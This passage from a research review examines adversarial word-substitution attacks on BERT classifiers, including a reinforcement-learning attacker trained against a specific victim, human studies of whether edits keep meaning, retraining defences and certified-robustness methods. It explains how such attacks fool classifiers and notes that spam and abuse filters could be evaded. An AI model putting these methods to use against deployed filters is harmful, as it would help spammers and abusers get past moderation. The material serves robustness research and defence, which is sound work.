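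Differences in experimental settings can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. BERT-Attack does better than TextFooler on Yelp in its own paper, but in the CLARE paper it succeeds on 71.8% of reviews, compared with 77.0% for TextFooler. A success rate copied from another paper is therefore a poor baseline.

Later papers still compare new attacks with previously published figures. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*, report that their attack cuts BERT's accuracy on AG News to 6.7%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack. They describe running BERT-Attack themselves, but their figures for it match the published ones exactly on all four classification datasets. Their attack also finds the important words using the victim model's gradients, which BERT-Attack has no access to. Although the title refers to context, the program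 they describe takes its synonyms from the WordNet dictionary.

### Training the attacker on the victim model

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CLARE generate candidate words the same way for every victim model. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train the component that proposes words to learn which ones fool a particular victim. They test the method on NLI and generative models.

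The attacker is a BERT masked language model with most of its parameters frozen. Training adjusts only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters, in the last layers, which turn each position's vector into probabilities for 30,522 tokens. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and makes the ones that earn a reward more likely:

1. The attacker picks a few random positions in a training text x and draws a new token for each from its current probabilities.
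2. It queries the victim model with the edited text x′. The reward is the fall in confidence in the correct label, r = C(y | x) − C(y | x′).
3. The training program adjusts the attacker to increase r × log A(t | x) for each new token t, where A is the probability that the attacker gave to t.

Training makes a token more probable in similar contexts if it lowers the victim's confidence, for example by 0.4, and less probable if it raises the confidence. The attack is still black-box because it needs only the victim's confidence scores. After training, the attacker ranks the words much as TextFooler does, takes the top three and tries up to 40 tokens for each.

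The table gives the results on BERT when the attacks edited the second sentence. The untrained attacker is the same program without the reinforcement learning. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of text as the training data (matched) and one from other kinds (mismatched).

| Dataset | After-attack accuracy, trained (%) | After-attack accuracy, untrained (%) | Queries, trained | Queries, untrained |
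|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.03 | 5.73 | 13 | 18 |
| MNLI, matched | 0.90 | 3.00 | 15 | 14 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.80 | 2.10 | 16 | 32 |

After training, RL-Attack lowers BERT's accuracy to about 2% or less with fewer than 20 queries on average. Four attacks that use only BERT's predicted label lower it to 1.3% on SNLI, but with 1,000 queries. Most of RL-Attack's strength doesn't come from training, since the untrained version already lowers accuracy to below 6% on all three test sets.

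The query counts also leave out training, when the attacker queries the same BERT classifier that it later attacks. TextFooler needs no training, so comparing its 60 queries per SNLI pair with RL-Attack's 13 is fair only if the training queries are spread over a very large number of attacks. At least one baseline figure is also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues give the classifier's accuracy on SNLI after BERT-Attack as 5.73%, the same figure as for their untrained attacker, but Linyang Li and colleagues reported 7.4%.

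The modification rates don't seem comparable either. RL-Attack's rate on SNLI is 5.1%, which would be less than half a word in an eight-word sentence, so it must refer to the whole sentence pair. TextFooler's 18.5% refers to the second sentence alone. If RL-Attack's similarity score also covers the whole pair, the unedited first sentence would raise it, and the 0.65 would not be comparable with TextFooler's 0.45.

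RL-Attack also has weaker safeguards on wording than the attacks from 2020. Chen and colleagues designed its reward to add a similarity score to the fall in confidence, but they set the similarity score's weight to zero in the final version. They acknowledge that the attack has no explicit check on grammar. In their NLI example, it replaces the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", so the sentence ends in "peopleg". This changes BERT's prediction from "entailment" with 92% confidence to "neutral" with 58%.

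This is still an adversarial example, since a reader would see a typing error and give the same answer as before. But it is closer to the misspelling attacks of 2018 than to attacks that choose words from context. BERT's vocabulary includes pieces of words, and the "g" is presumably one of them. BERT-Attack joins such pieces into whole words and checks their perplexity, while BAE discards them. An attacker rewarded only for lowering the victim's confidence has no reason to do either.

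## Human studies of whether the altered text keeps its meaning

An attack's success rate overstates a classifier's errors if some of the edits also changed the correct label. Only human readers can tell how often that happens, and the TextFooler, BERT-Attack and CLARE papers each include a human study.

### The attack authors' own checks

Jin and colleagues mixed 100 altered film reviews from MR and 100 altered SNLI pairs with their originals and asked people to judge them. Two university-educated native English speakers completed each task. They gave the altered texts the same labels as the originals 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. They also judged whether each altered text was similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. However, the altered reviews came from an attack on an older recurrent network, so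 the 92% was not measured on the reviews that fooled BERT.

For BERT-Attack, Linyang Li and colleagues gave three annotators 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the annotators' majority label was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, so the edits changed or obscured the answer in about one pair in five. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair share many words, and editing these makes the pair harder to judge.

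The annotators also scored meaning, and the average fell from 3.9 for the original texts to 3.7 for the altered ones on MNLI, and from 4.1 to 3.9 on IMDB. An unaltered text cannot differ in meaning from itself, so a score of 3.9 for the originals suggests that the annotators were rating how much sense each text made. The small drop is therefore weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning.

Dianqi Li and colleagues took 300 AG News items that both CLARE and TextFooler had successfully attacked, and had five crowdworkers make each judgement. The workers' labels matched the dataset's for 68.0% of CLARE's texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's and 71% of the unaltered items. These differences are too small to mean much, since each attack's figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

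The 71% is the more surprising figure, because readers rejected the dataset's own label for 29% of the unaltered items. Dianqi Li and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between topics such as Business and Science/Technology. Their choice of items may have increased the disagreement, since items on the border between two topics should be easier to attack.

The same workers judged CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original in 56.1% of responses and TextFooler's closer in 15.8%. But they were told to ignore changes to names and numbers. In a baseball report, CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT", and TextFooler changed "Padres Blank Dodgers" to "Dodger Blank Yanks". A worker who followed the instructions would have overlooked much of the change in meaning in both.

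### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Morris and colleagues argue that asking people about similarity favours the attacks, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They showed crowdworkers the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked them to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful attacks per combination of dataset and attack method.

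TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those from Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages are below 4, "agree", which Morris and colleagues had set as the minimum for preserved meaning. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. This is far less agreement than on the PAWS labels, partly because the scale offers five answers instead of two.

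Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. Based on workers' ratings of word pairs, they required a replacement word to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original. Workers also rated texts produced under five sentence-similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and on average agreed that meaning was preserved at 0.98. The new version measures sentence similarity with a BERT encoder instead of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects any edit that adds an error detected by LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker.

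The table shows the results on BERT, with ratings on the five-point scale and success rates in percent. The last two columns show the stricter attack with one of its thresholds removed.

| Dataset | Rating, original limits | Rating, stricter limits | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits | Stricter, no word threshold | Stricter, no sentence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 87.1 | 45.0 |
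| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 74.6 | 22.9 |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 52.9 | 28.7 |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5 | 7.2 | 69.8 | 31.2 |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1 | 14.8 | 82.7 | 44.4 |

Most of TextFooler's successful attacks disappear when its edits are restricted to ones that readers judge to preserve the meaning. Some that remain are clear errors by the classifier. For example, one review advises the reader to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" makes BERT classify the review as positive.

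Some of the examples lost in the fall in success may have been valid, because a strict filter also blocks good replacements that score low. It also lets some bad ones through, since an average of 4 can include lower ratings. Morris and colleagues have no human ratings for SNLI and MNLI, and they applied the thresholds from reviews to both.

### Rating one replacement at a time

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) suspected that people skim when they compare two long texts, so they had crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judge individual word replacements from four attacks on BERT. For each attack, the workers saw 100 word pairs alone and another 100 within an 11-word stretch of text. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, where 5 meant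 "somewhat agree".

The table gives the ratings for replacements shown in context. Success rates are percentages, with AG News first and Yelp second. For the last column, Hauser and colleagues also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the old and new words, as TextFooler already does.

| Attack | Average rating | Share rated above 5 (%) | Success rate | Success rate with word filter |
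|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24 | 85.0 / 90.5 | 85.0 / 90.5 |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13 | 65.0 / 92.2 | 16.4 / 33.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7 | 79.4 / 93.5 | 20.7 / 49.5 |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3 | 14.3 / 31.5 | 0.3 / 0.4 |

The attacks that take their words from BERT got the lowest ratings, which suggests that words that fit a sentence don't reliably preserve its meaning. Even the loose word filter removed most of these attacks' successes on AG News.

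Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. Nobody rated the complete texts, however. The figure comes from a calculation. Let q be the share of replacements that readers accept and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words. If every replacement in a text must be acceptable, and they are independent of one another, the share of valid attacks is

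p(1)q + p(2)q² + p(3)q³ + …

For TextFooler, q is about 0.24, so a text has a 24% chance of being valid with one replacement, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. The average chance, given the number of words TextFooler changed in each text, is about 4%. It is slightly lower for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

The result assumes that the replacements in a text are good or bad independently of each other. If every text had three replacements and the good ones all fell in the same texts, 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues expect the estimate to be too high rather than too low, because readers may reject a text with several changes even if they would accept each change alone. Ratings of whole texts with the changes highlighted, like those Morris and colleagues collected, don't require this assumption.

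### How many replacements are synonyms?

Researchers can also check substitutions against a dictionary, which does not depend on raters' patience. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 4,140 texts in which PWWS had fooled a BERT classifier on AG News. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, which groups them by sense. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". But PWWS can also choose "urge", which belongs to a different sense of "recommend".

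Of the 26,600 replacements, about 20% were synonyms for the sense used in the text and 75% were synonyms for a different sense. Nearly all the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. This fits the ratings collected by Hauser and colleagues, in which readers gave PWWS's word pairs 3.83 out of 7 when they saw the words alone and 2.70 when they saw them in context.

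Chiang and Lee also looked at the first 30 candidates that other methods propose for a word. TextFooler's adjusted vectors supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms for the right sense of the word and 1.01 for a wrong sense. BERT supplied an average of 0.14 synonyms for the right sense when the original word was visible and 0.08 when it was masked. When the word was masked, BERT also proposed an antonym for about one word in seventeen. About 27 to 29 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or forms of the original word.

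These counts probably understate how many replacements a reader would accept. A program guessed the sense of each word, and its mistakes would put some good replacements in the wrong group. WordNet also leaves out some acceptable replacements. For example, "I highly endorse it" keeps the meaning of the review, but "endorse" would count as unrelated because WordNet does not list it with "recommend". The candidate counts also cover the lists before the attacks apply their filters.

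### When people write the attacks

If valid word-replacement attacks are rare, the programs may be choosing words badly. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* by asking 43 crowdworkers to create the attacks instead. The workers could replace words in IMDB reviews but not add or delete any, and were instructed to preserve the meaning and grammar. After each change, they saw a RoBERTa classifier's prediction and confidence. Colours marked the words that most influenced its prediction.

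The crowdworkers changed the classifier's prediction on 48.8% of 170 reviews. In a practice round without the restrictions on meaning and grammar, they had changed it 86% of the time. Researchers with experience in language processing also tried the restricted task and did worse.

Three or four people from a separate group then rated each text's sentiment and naturalness from 1 to 5. The table compares the workers with four programs on the same reviews. SememePSO is an attack from 2020 that picks words by their smallest units of meaning. The fourth column is the product of the second and third. The last two columns cover only successful attacks that kept the sentiment.

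| Attacker | Success rate (%) | Successes that kept the sentiment (%) | Success with sentiment kept (%) | Queries | Loss of naturalness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8 | 58 | 28 | 10.9 | 0.50 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2 | 86 | 33 | 3,558 | −0.16 |
| TextFooler | 99.4 | 93 | 92 | 515 | 0.67 |
| BAE, replacement only | 43.0 | 82 | 35 | 293 | 0.20 |
| SememePSO | 100.0 | 82 | 82 | 140,956 | 0.17 |

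The products are slightly too high because Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average sentiment rating of exactly 3. Even so, TextFooler found far more valid adversarial examples than the workers did. The workers often reversed the sentiment despite their instructions, presumably because that is the most obvious way to change a sentiment classifier's prediction. Their texts were not significantly more or less natural than the programs'.

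People needed only 10.9 queries on average, but this excludes the queries used to colour the words, about one per word, or some 215 for an IMDB review of average length. TextFooler's total of 515 presumably includes those queries, so comparing the two figures is misleading. The human average also covers only the workers' valid successes, and few people would try hundreds of replacements before giving up.

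### Changed meaning and changed labels

Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of TextFooler's successes kept the sentiment, while Hauser and colleagues estimated that only 4% kept the meaning. The datasets differ, but the gap exists mainly because a text can lose its exact meaning and still keep its label. In an IMDB review that called a film "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen", TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", which turned the phrase into praise. Readers of the full altered review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, but the classifier changed its prediction to positive. This attack is invalid by Hauser and colleagues' standard because it changed the meaning, even though the classifier got the sentiment wrong.

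CLARE's best-known NLI example can be judged the same way. In the first sentence, a woman snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened". The second sentence is "She became frustrated when the spell didn't work", and the correct label is neutral because the first sentence gives no information about her feelings. CLARE changed the end of the first sentence to "nothing unexpected happened", and BERT's prediction changed to "contradiction".

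The edit clearly changes the meaning. In the original the spell had failed, but in the edited version it may have done exactly what she expected. The new wording does not say that the spell worked, so on a literal reading "neutral" is still correct and BERT's answer is wrong. However, a reader who takes "nothing unexpected" as a hint that it worked could reasonably choose "contradiction", so this example is weak evidence.

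Another of CLARE's MNLI edits is more convincing. It changes "address these issues" to "eliminate these issues" in a sentence about Wall Street. The pair's second sentence says that Wall Street faces issues that need to be addressed. This still follows from the edited sentence, but BERT's prediction changes from "entailment" to "neutral".

Jin and colleagues give the change from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" as a possible error of TextFooler. The meaning barely shifts, but the correct label changes. A classifier that kept its original prediction would count as robust, although it would be overstable. Small changes of meaning therefore matter more in NLI than in sentiment analysis, which is consistent with the lower agreement that Jin and colleagues and Linyang Li and colleagues found on NLI pairs.

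### Why similarity scores miss changed meaning

The attacks rely on similarity scores to exclude such errors. Hauser and colleagues found that readers were more likely to accept a replacement when its word similarity or sentence similarity was high. But readers also accepted some replacements with low scores, so no threshold separates good edits from bad ones.

Changing one word in a long review barely lowers its sentence similarity to the original, so a sentence threshold alone did little to stop the attack in Morris and colleagues' tests on IMDB. With that threshold at 0.98 and no word threshold, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler. In Hauser and colleagues' tests, BAE had to reach a sentence similarity of 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack, but its replacements got the lowest ratings of any attack tested.

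Short texts do not solve the problem, because the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in them. The encoder also has no information about the task, so it cannot treat "kid" and "girl" as interchangeable in a film review but different in an NLI pair.

The usual evidence for these encoders also overstates how well they judge altered text. The Universal Sentence Encoder's scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, so they explain about 61% of the variation in those ratings (0.782² ≈ 0.61). That benchmark includes both unrelated sentences and near-identical ones, which are easy to tell apart. An attack produces only pairs that share most of their words, where differences in meaning are harder to score.

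An attack also searches for edits that pass the filter, so it tends to find the filter's mistakes. Suppose the encoder wrongly accepts one harmful candidate in 50, at random. An attack that tries 50 candidates per word would then find at least one such mistake for 64% of the words (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If harmful candidates are also the most likely to change the prediction, the attack will often choose them.

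### What readers notice, and whether it matters

Several attack papers call their edits imperceptible, a term from image attacks. The nearest equivalent for text is an edit that a reader would not suspect. Morris and colleagues showed crowdworkers a mix of original film reviews and TextFooler's versions, one at a time, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly suspected 19% of the originals. Their accuracy fell to 58.8% when TextFooler's edits had to meet the stricter limits.

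Many of TextFooler's edits are easy to spot because they contain errors that people seldom make. LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. These errors include "they does" and "a grates, lanky flick". The stricter attack adds no errors that LanguageTool can detect, but Chiang and Lee found that LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms, so some errors probably remain.

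Some attackers don't need to hide their edits or preserve the exact meaning. A spammer wants to get past the filter and still sell something. In an invented example, changing "Win a free cruise today" to "Win a free holiday tonight" alters the meaning, but the message serves the same purpose and a reader would still call it spam. A writer of abuse can likewise swap one insult for another. Morris and colleagues accept that some uses need fewer or looser checks than theirs. They mention people who share a pirated document, whose readers know about the edits and don't mind as long as the content survives.

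The 96% to 99% figure is therefore a poor measure of the danger to spam and abuse filters, which depends on whether readers still recognise the message for what it is and whether it still works on them. None of these studies tested this, since their texts were reviews, news items and NLI pairs. The sentiment ratings suggest that a text's purpose often survives, but garbled wording could still make an advertisement useless. The argument also doesn't apply to NLI, where the label depends on the exact meaning of the sentences.

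### How much of the brittleness remains

Most of the measured brittleness remains when the test is whether readers still give the assumed label. The table applies the attack authors' own checks to their success rates. All figures are percentages. The lower figure in the last column is the success rate multiplied by readers' agreement with the assumed label. The higher figure also allows for readers' disagreement with the original texts' labels. Jin and colleagues compared readers' labels for the two versions directly, so their results don't need that allowance.

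| Attack and dataset | Success rate | Agreement on originals | Agreement on altered texts | Success with valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, MR (recurrent network) | 96.2 | – | 92 | 89 |
| TextFooler, SNLI | 95.5 | – | 85 | 81 |
| BERT-Attack, IMDB | 87.5 | 91 | 85 | 74–82 |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI (first sentence edited) | 86.0 | 90 | 70 | 60–67 |
| CLARE, AG News | 79.1 | 71 | 68 | 54–76 |

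These are rough estimates from samples of 100 to 300 texts. The independent ratings of TextFooler on IMDB support the high figures for sentiment, as they leave a success rate of about 92%.

Attacks succeed much less often if the edited text must also keep its meaning. Morris and colleagues' stricter attack succeeds on 5% to 15% of inputs, and Hauser and colleagues' estimate for TextFooler implies 3% to 4%. These low rates support Hauser and colleagues' view that BERT is fairly robust to true synonyms. They do not show that BERT correctly classifies the other altered texts, many of which readers still label easily. However, an error on garbled text is weaker evidence of how BERT would handle ordinary writing.

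A better search for synonyms would probably not raise the low success rates much. When Morris and colleagues combined their strict limits with the genetic search, success on MR rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the search used about 4,400 queries per review instead of 27. Other kinds of edit might succeed more often. The strict word threshold compares each new word with the one it replaces, so it cannot be applied to CLARE's insertions, which replace nothing.

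## Retraining experiments and mathematical guarantees

If a classifier is brittle because its training data lack a certain kind of example, adding such examples should make it less brittle. Adding PAWS pairs to BERT's training data reduced its errors on word order. Researchers have tried the same approach against word-replacement attacks, adding the attacks' outputs to the training data. Others have looked for classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under every allowed replacement.

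### Retraining on an attack's outputs

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on the training texts of MR and SNLI and added the altered texts that fooled BERT to the training data, keeping their original labels. They then retrained BERT and attacked it with TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. TextFooler also had to change more of the words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR and 20.1% instead of 18.5% on SNLI. Assuming accuracy on unedited texts stayed the same, the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 78.3% on MR and from 95.5% to 90.7% on SNLI.

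Dianqi Li and colleagues did the same with CLARE on AG News. They retrained BERT and TextCNN, a small convolutional network, using either all the training data or a tenth of it. The table gives percentages before and after retraining.

| Victim model | Accuracy on unedited items | CLARE's success rate | Modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all data | 95.0 → 94.8 | 79.1 → 61.1 | 6.1 → 11.2 |
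| TextCNN, all data | 91.2 → 90.7 | 92.7 → 82.4 | 5.0 → 5.8 |
| BERT, 10% of data | 92.5 → 92.5 | 96.1 → 83.8 | 5.4 → 13.0 |
| TextCNN, 10% of data | 83.6 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 95.5 | 5.6 → 5.9 |

Retraining with all the data cut CLARE's success rate against BERT by 18.0 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. CLARE then had to change about five words instead of three in an item of average length, but it still succeeded against the retrained model on most items.

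More ordinary training data also made BERT harder to attack. Cutting the training set to a tenth of its size lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points but raised CLARE's success rate from 79.1% to 96.1%. Adding adversarial examples to the smaller set lowered the rate to 83.8%, still above the 79.1% for the full set without them.

Both experiments assume that an altered text keeps its original label, which is not always true, especially in NLI. If an edit changes "kid" to "girl" and the pair goes into the training data as an entailment, the model learns to ignore a difference that matters. Retraining could therefore make a model less oversensitive but more overstable. A second TextFooler attack would not reveal this, because it counts an unchanged prediction as correct.

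### Why a new attack still succeeds

An attack can alter a text in far more ways than a training set can include. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) counted the versions of each IMDB review that an attacker could make from a list of allowed replacements. The median number of versions per review was 10³¹, and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. Retraining adds a handful of these at most, and a new attack can search the rest.

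Their results for small networks without BERT's pre-training fit this explanation. After an attack on IMDB, accuracy was 8% with normal training and 35% when the training data included altered copies of the reviews. On SNLI, where the attack could change only the short second sentence, altered copies raised accuracy from 41% to 71%. The copies probably helped more on SNLI because a short sentence has far fewer possible versions.

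A model can also classify nearly all the altered versions of a text correctly and still be easy to attack. Suppose a retrained model misclassifies a random 1% of them. It would score 99% on randomly chosen versions, but an attack that tried 150 would find an error 78% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰).

Testing the retrained model on saved examples from the first attack would make retraining look more effective. Many of TextFooler's examples do not transfer to other models, so a new model may classify them correctly whether or not it has trained on adversarial examples. A fair test on saved examples would compare the retrained model with a second BERT newly trained on the original data alone.

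PAWS is also a fixed test set, but nobody selected its pairs because they fooled a particular model, so BERT's much larger gain from retraining on PAWS is not due to such selection.

The different results also suggest that the failures have different causes. The PAWS pairs all exploit one shortcut, which several thousand counterexamples can correct. Synonym attacks seem to exploit many separate weaknesses that vary from text to text. However, the small gains could also be due to weak experiments, since both groups retrained only once on the attack's outputs. Training against every allowed version of a text at once is a stronger test.

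### Certified robustness and interval bounds

Let S(xᵢ) be the list of words that may replace the word xᵢ, including xᵢ itself. A classifier f is certifiably robust on a text x with the correct label y if someone can prove that

f(x̃) = y for every x̃ whose words all come from the matching lists.

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts for which the proof succeeds. No attack that uses only substitutions from the lists can reduce accuracy below this figure.

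Trying all 10³¹ versions of a review is impossible, so Jia and colleagues calculate limits on what the network can output, a method called interval bound propagation:

1. For each word in the text, a program takes the vectors of all the allowed words and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
2. It carries these ranges through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 0 and 1 and b is between 0 and 3, its output must be between −3 and 2.
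3. If the correct label wins even at the worst end of the final range, no combination of allowed words can change the prediction.

In an invented example, a classifier adds up one number per word and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. Each word in the review "delightful though slow" can stay or be replaced by one of eight substitutes, which makes 9³ = 729 versions. The lowest number that any allowed word can contribute is 0.7 in the first position, 0.1 in the second and −0.6 in the third. The lowest possible sum is 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is above zero, so finding these three minimums is enough to certify all 729 versions as positive.

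If someone adds "nice", which contributes only 0.3, to the list for "delightful", the lowest possible sum falls to 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.2. The proof then fails, even though the classifier has not changed. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the list of allowed words as well as the model.

In this example, the failed proof means that a successful attack exists, because an attacker can pick the worst word in every position. In a real network, the proof can fail even though no attack would succeed. Suppose one unit outputs a, another outputs −a, and the next layer adds them. The sum is always zero, but the method treats the two ranges as independent, so if a is between 0 and 1, it calculates a range of −1 to 1 for the sum. Such errors build up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that on BERT the ranges became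 too wide to use.

Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by making them part of the training. The training program minimised

(1 − κ) × (normal loss) + κ × (upper limit on the loss over all allowed versions),

where κ starts at 0 and gradually increases. The ranges also start out artificially narrow and grow to full size. The resulting models kept 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. On IMDB this was 40 points better than adding altered copies, but on SNLI it was only four points better.

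Small networks can resist these substitutions after a different kind of training, so their design alone does not explain their brittleness. Ordinary training does little to keep predictions constant across synonyms when accuracy on the test texts doesn't depend on it. But training that provides the guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy on unedited text. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) found in *S-GBT* that interval training reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%, and a recurrent network's accuracy on Yahoo questions from 74.7% to 54.3%.

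### Random substitution with a vote

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies BERT using only its predictions. The method defines a set of up to 100 related words for each word. To classify a text, it makes many copies, replaces each word in each copy with a random member of that word's set, and runs BERT on every copy. The most common label is the final answer.

The proof relies on the overlap between the sets. If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, most of the synonym's related words are the same as before, so the random copies are also much the same. Let qₓ be the smallest share of a word's set that also belongs to the set of any allowed synonym. The attacker can then change a label's share of the vote by at most

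q = 1 − (the product of qₓ over all words in the text).

Substitutions could lower the correct label's share of the votes by up to q and raise its closest rival's by up to q, so the prediction is guaranteed not to change if the correct label leads by more than 2q. Suppose the votes are split 90% to 10%, and each word's set has an overlap of at least 0.98 with those of its synonyms. For a three-word text, q = 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06, and the lead of 0.80 is well above the required 0.12. For 50 words, q ≈ 0.64, so the guarantee would require a lead of more than 1.27, but a lead cannot exceed 1.

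Longer texts can be certified only if the overlap is complete for most words. Ye and colleagues achieve this by following chains of synonyms. If a chain contains fewer than 100 words, they use the whole chain as the set for every word in it. Replacing one of these words with another then has no effect on the vote. But a chain can connect words with very different meanings, which the voting system then can't distinguish.

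The size of the sets therefore involves a trade-off. With at most 20 words per set, a convolutional network had 88.5% accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy. Raising the limit to 100 words changed these figures to 88.1% and 81.2%, but raising it to 1,000 lowered both, to 67.5% and 65.1%.

With BERT, certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35%. TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues infer that their system would keep at least 87.35% accuracy under attack, but this is correct only for attacks that stay within their synonym table. The table includes words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, while TextFooler's published threshold is 0.7. The vote shares are also estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%. On Amazon reviews with a convolutional network, the method certified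 only 24.9% of the texts, though this was more than the 14.0% for Jia and colleagues' method.

Certified accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% for its own method on IMDB, 7.2% ahead of the next best. SAFER, one of the methods it compares, must therefore have scored about 70% or less, far below the 87.35% reported in the SAFER paper. The settings or word lists presumably differed. The 2022 paper also reports that SAFER's accuracy on unedited text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased, and attributes this drop to the links between unrelated words.

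### Edits outside the guarantee

These proofs cover one-for-one replacements from a synonym list, but not CLARE's insertions and merges or any word missing from the list. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words to future work. They mention one crude solution, adding an "unknown word" token to every word's synonyms.

The guarantee also doesn't cover reordering. Jia and colleagues certified bag-of-words models, which ignore word order. Such a model could be provably robust to synonym substitution and still fail on PAWS.

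A listed word that is not a true synonym creates a different problem. If "girl" is on the list for "kid", a certified NLI model must give "a kid is running" and "a girl is running" the same label. When the premise makes the correct labels different, the model is therefore guaranteed to get at least one of them wrong. Many of the words that attacks treat as synonyms are not synonyms in context, so some of the accuracy lost in certified training may come from forcing the model to ignore real differences in meaning.

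### S-GBT: limiting how sharply the output can change

Researchers who published defences in 2026 differed in how hard they tried to break them. The weakest test reuses examples saved from an attack on the undefended model. A stronger test runs the attack on the defended model, and the strongest uses an attack designed to defeat that particular defence.

Bouri and colleagues use calculus to limit how far a classifier's output can move. Let M be an upper limit on the output's slope in each direction, and T an upper limit on how fast the slope itself can change. If replacing words shifts the input vectors by δ, the output changes by at most

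Σⱼ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

With a single input coordinate, M = 0.4, T = 0.2 and δ = 1, the limit is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. GBM, an earlier method by two of the three authors, uses only M. S-GBT makes the output smoother by adding penalties for large M and T to the training loss.

The paper claims up to 23.4 points more "certified robust accuracy" than earlier methods, but the figures come from running three attacks (PWWS, a genetic attack and SememePSO) rather than from counting the texts for which the formula proves the prediction safe. They also cover only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so they must be multiplied by the accuracy on unedited text to give after-attack accuracy. Each cell of the table gives GBM first and S-GBT second, in percent.

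| Model and dataset | Accuracy on unedited text | Reported figure under PWWS | Converted to after-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 90.2 / 79.4 | 76.3 / 80.3 | 68.8 / 63.8 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 89.6 / 88.4 | 76.8 / 86.1 | 68.8 / 76.1 |
| Convolutional, Yahoo | 72.8 / 63.3 | 66.2 / 88.6 | 48.2 / 56.1 |
| Recurrent, Yahoo | 73.0 / 66.4 | 67.0 / 88.0 | 48.9 / 58.4 |

After the conversion, S-GBT leads by less in three cases and trails in the fourth. Even this comparison may be too favorable to S-GBT. The reported figure for every older method is below its accuracy on unedited text, which is consistent with those figures already being shares of all inputs. If they are, GBM's figures need no conversion, and GBM is ahead in all four cases.

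Bouri and colleagues did not test BERT or an attack designed to defeat S-GBT. All three attacks they used query the model without using its gradients. The method also assumes that edits leave the number of words unchanged, so it does not cover insertions or deletions.

### RTD-Guard: detecting altered texts

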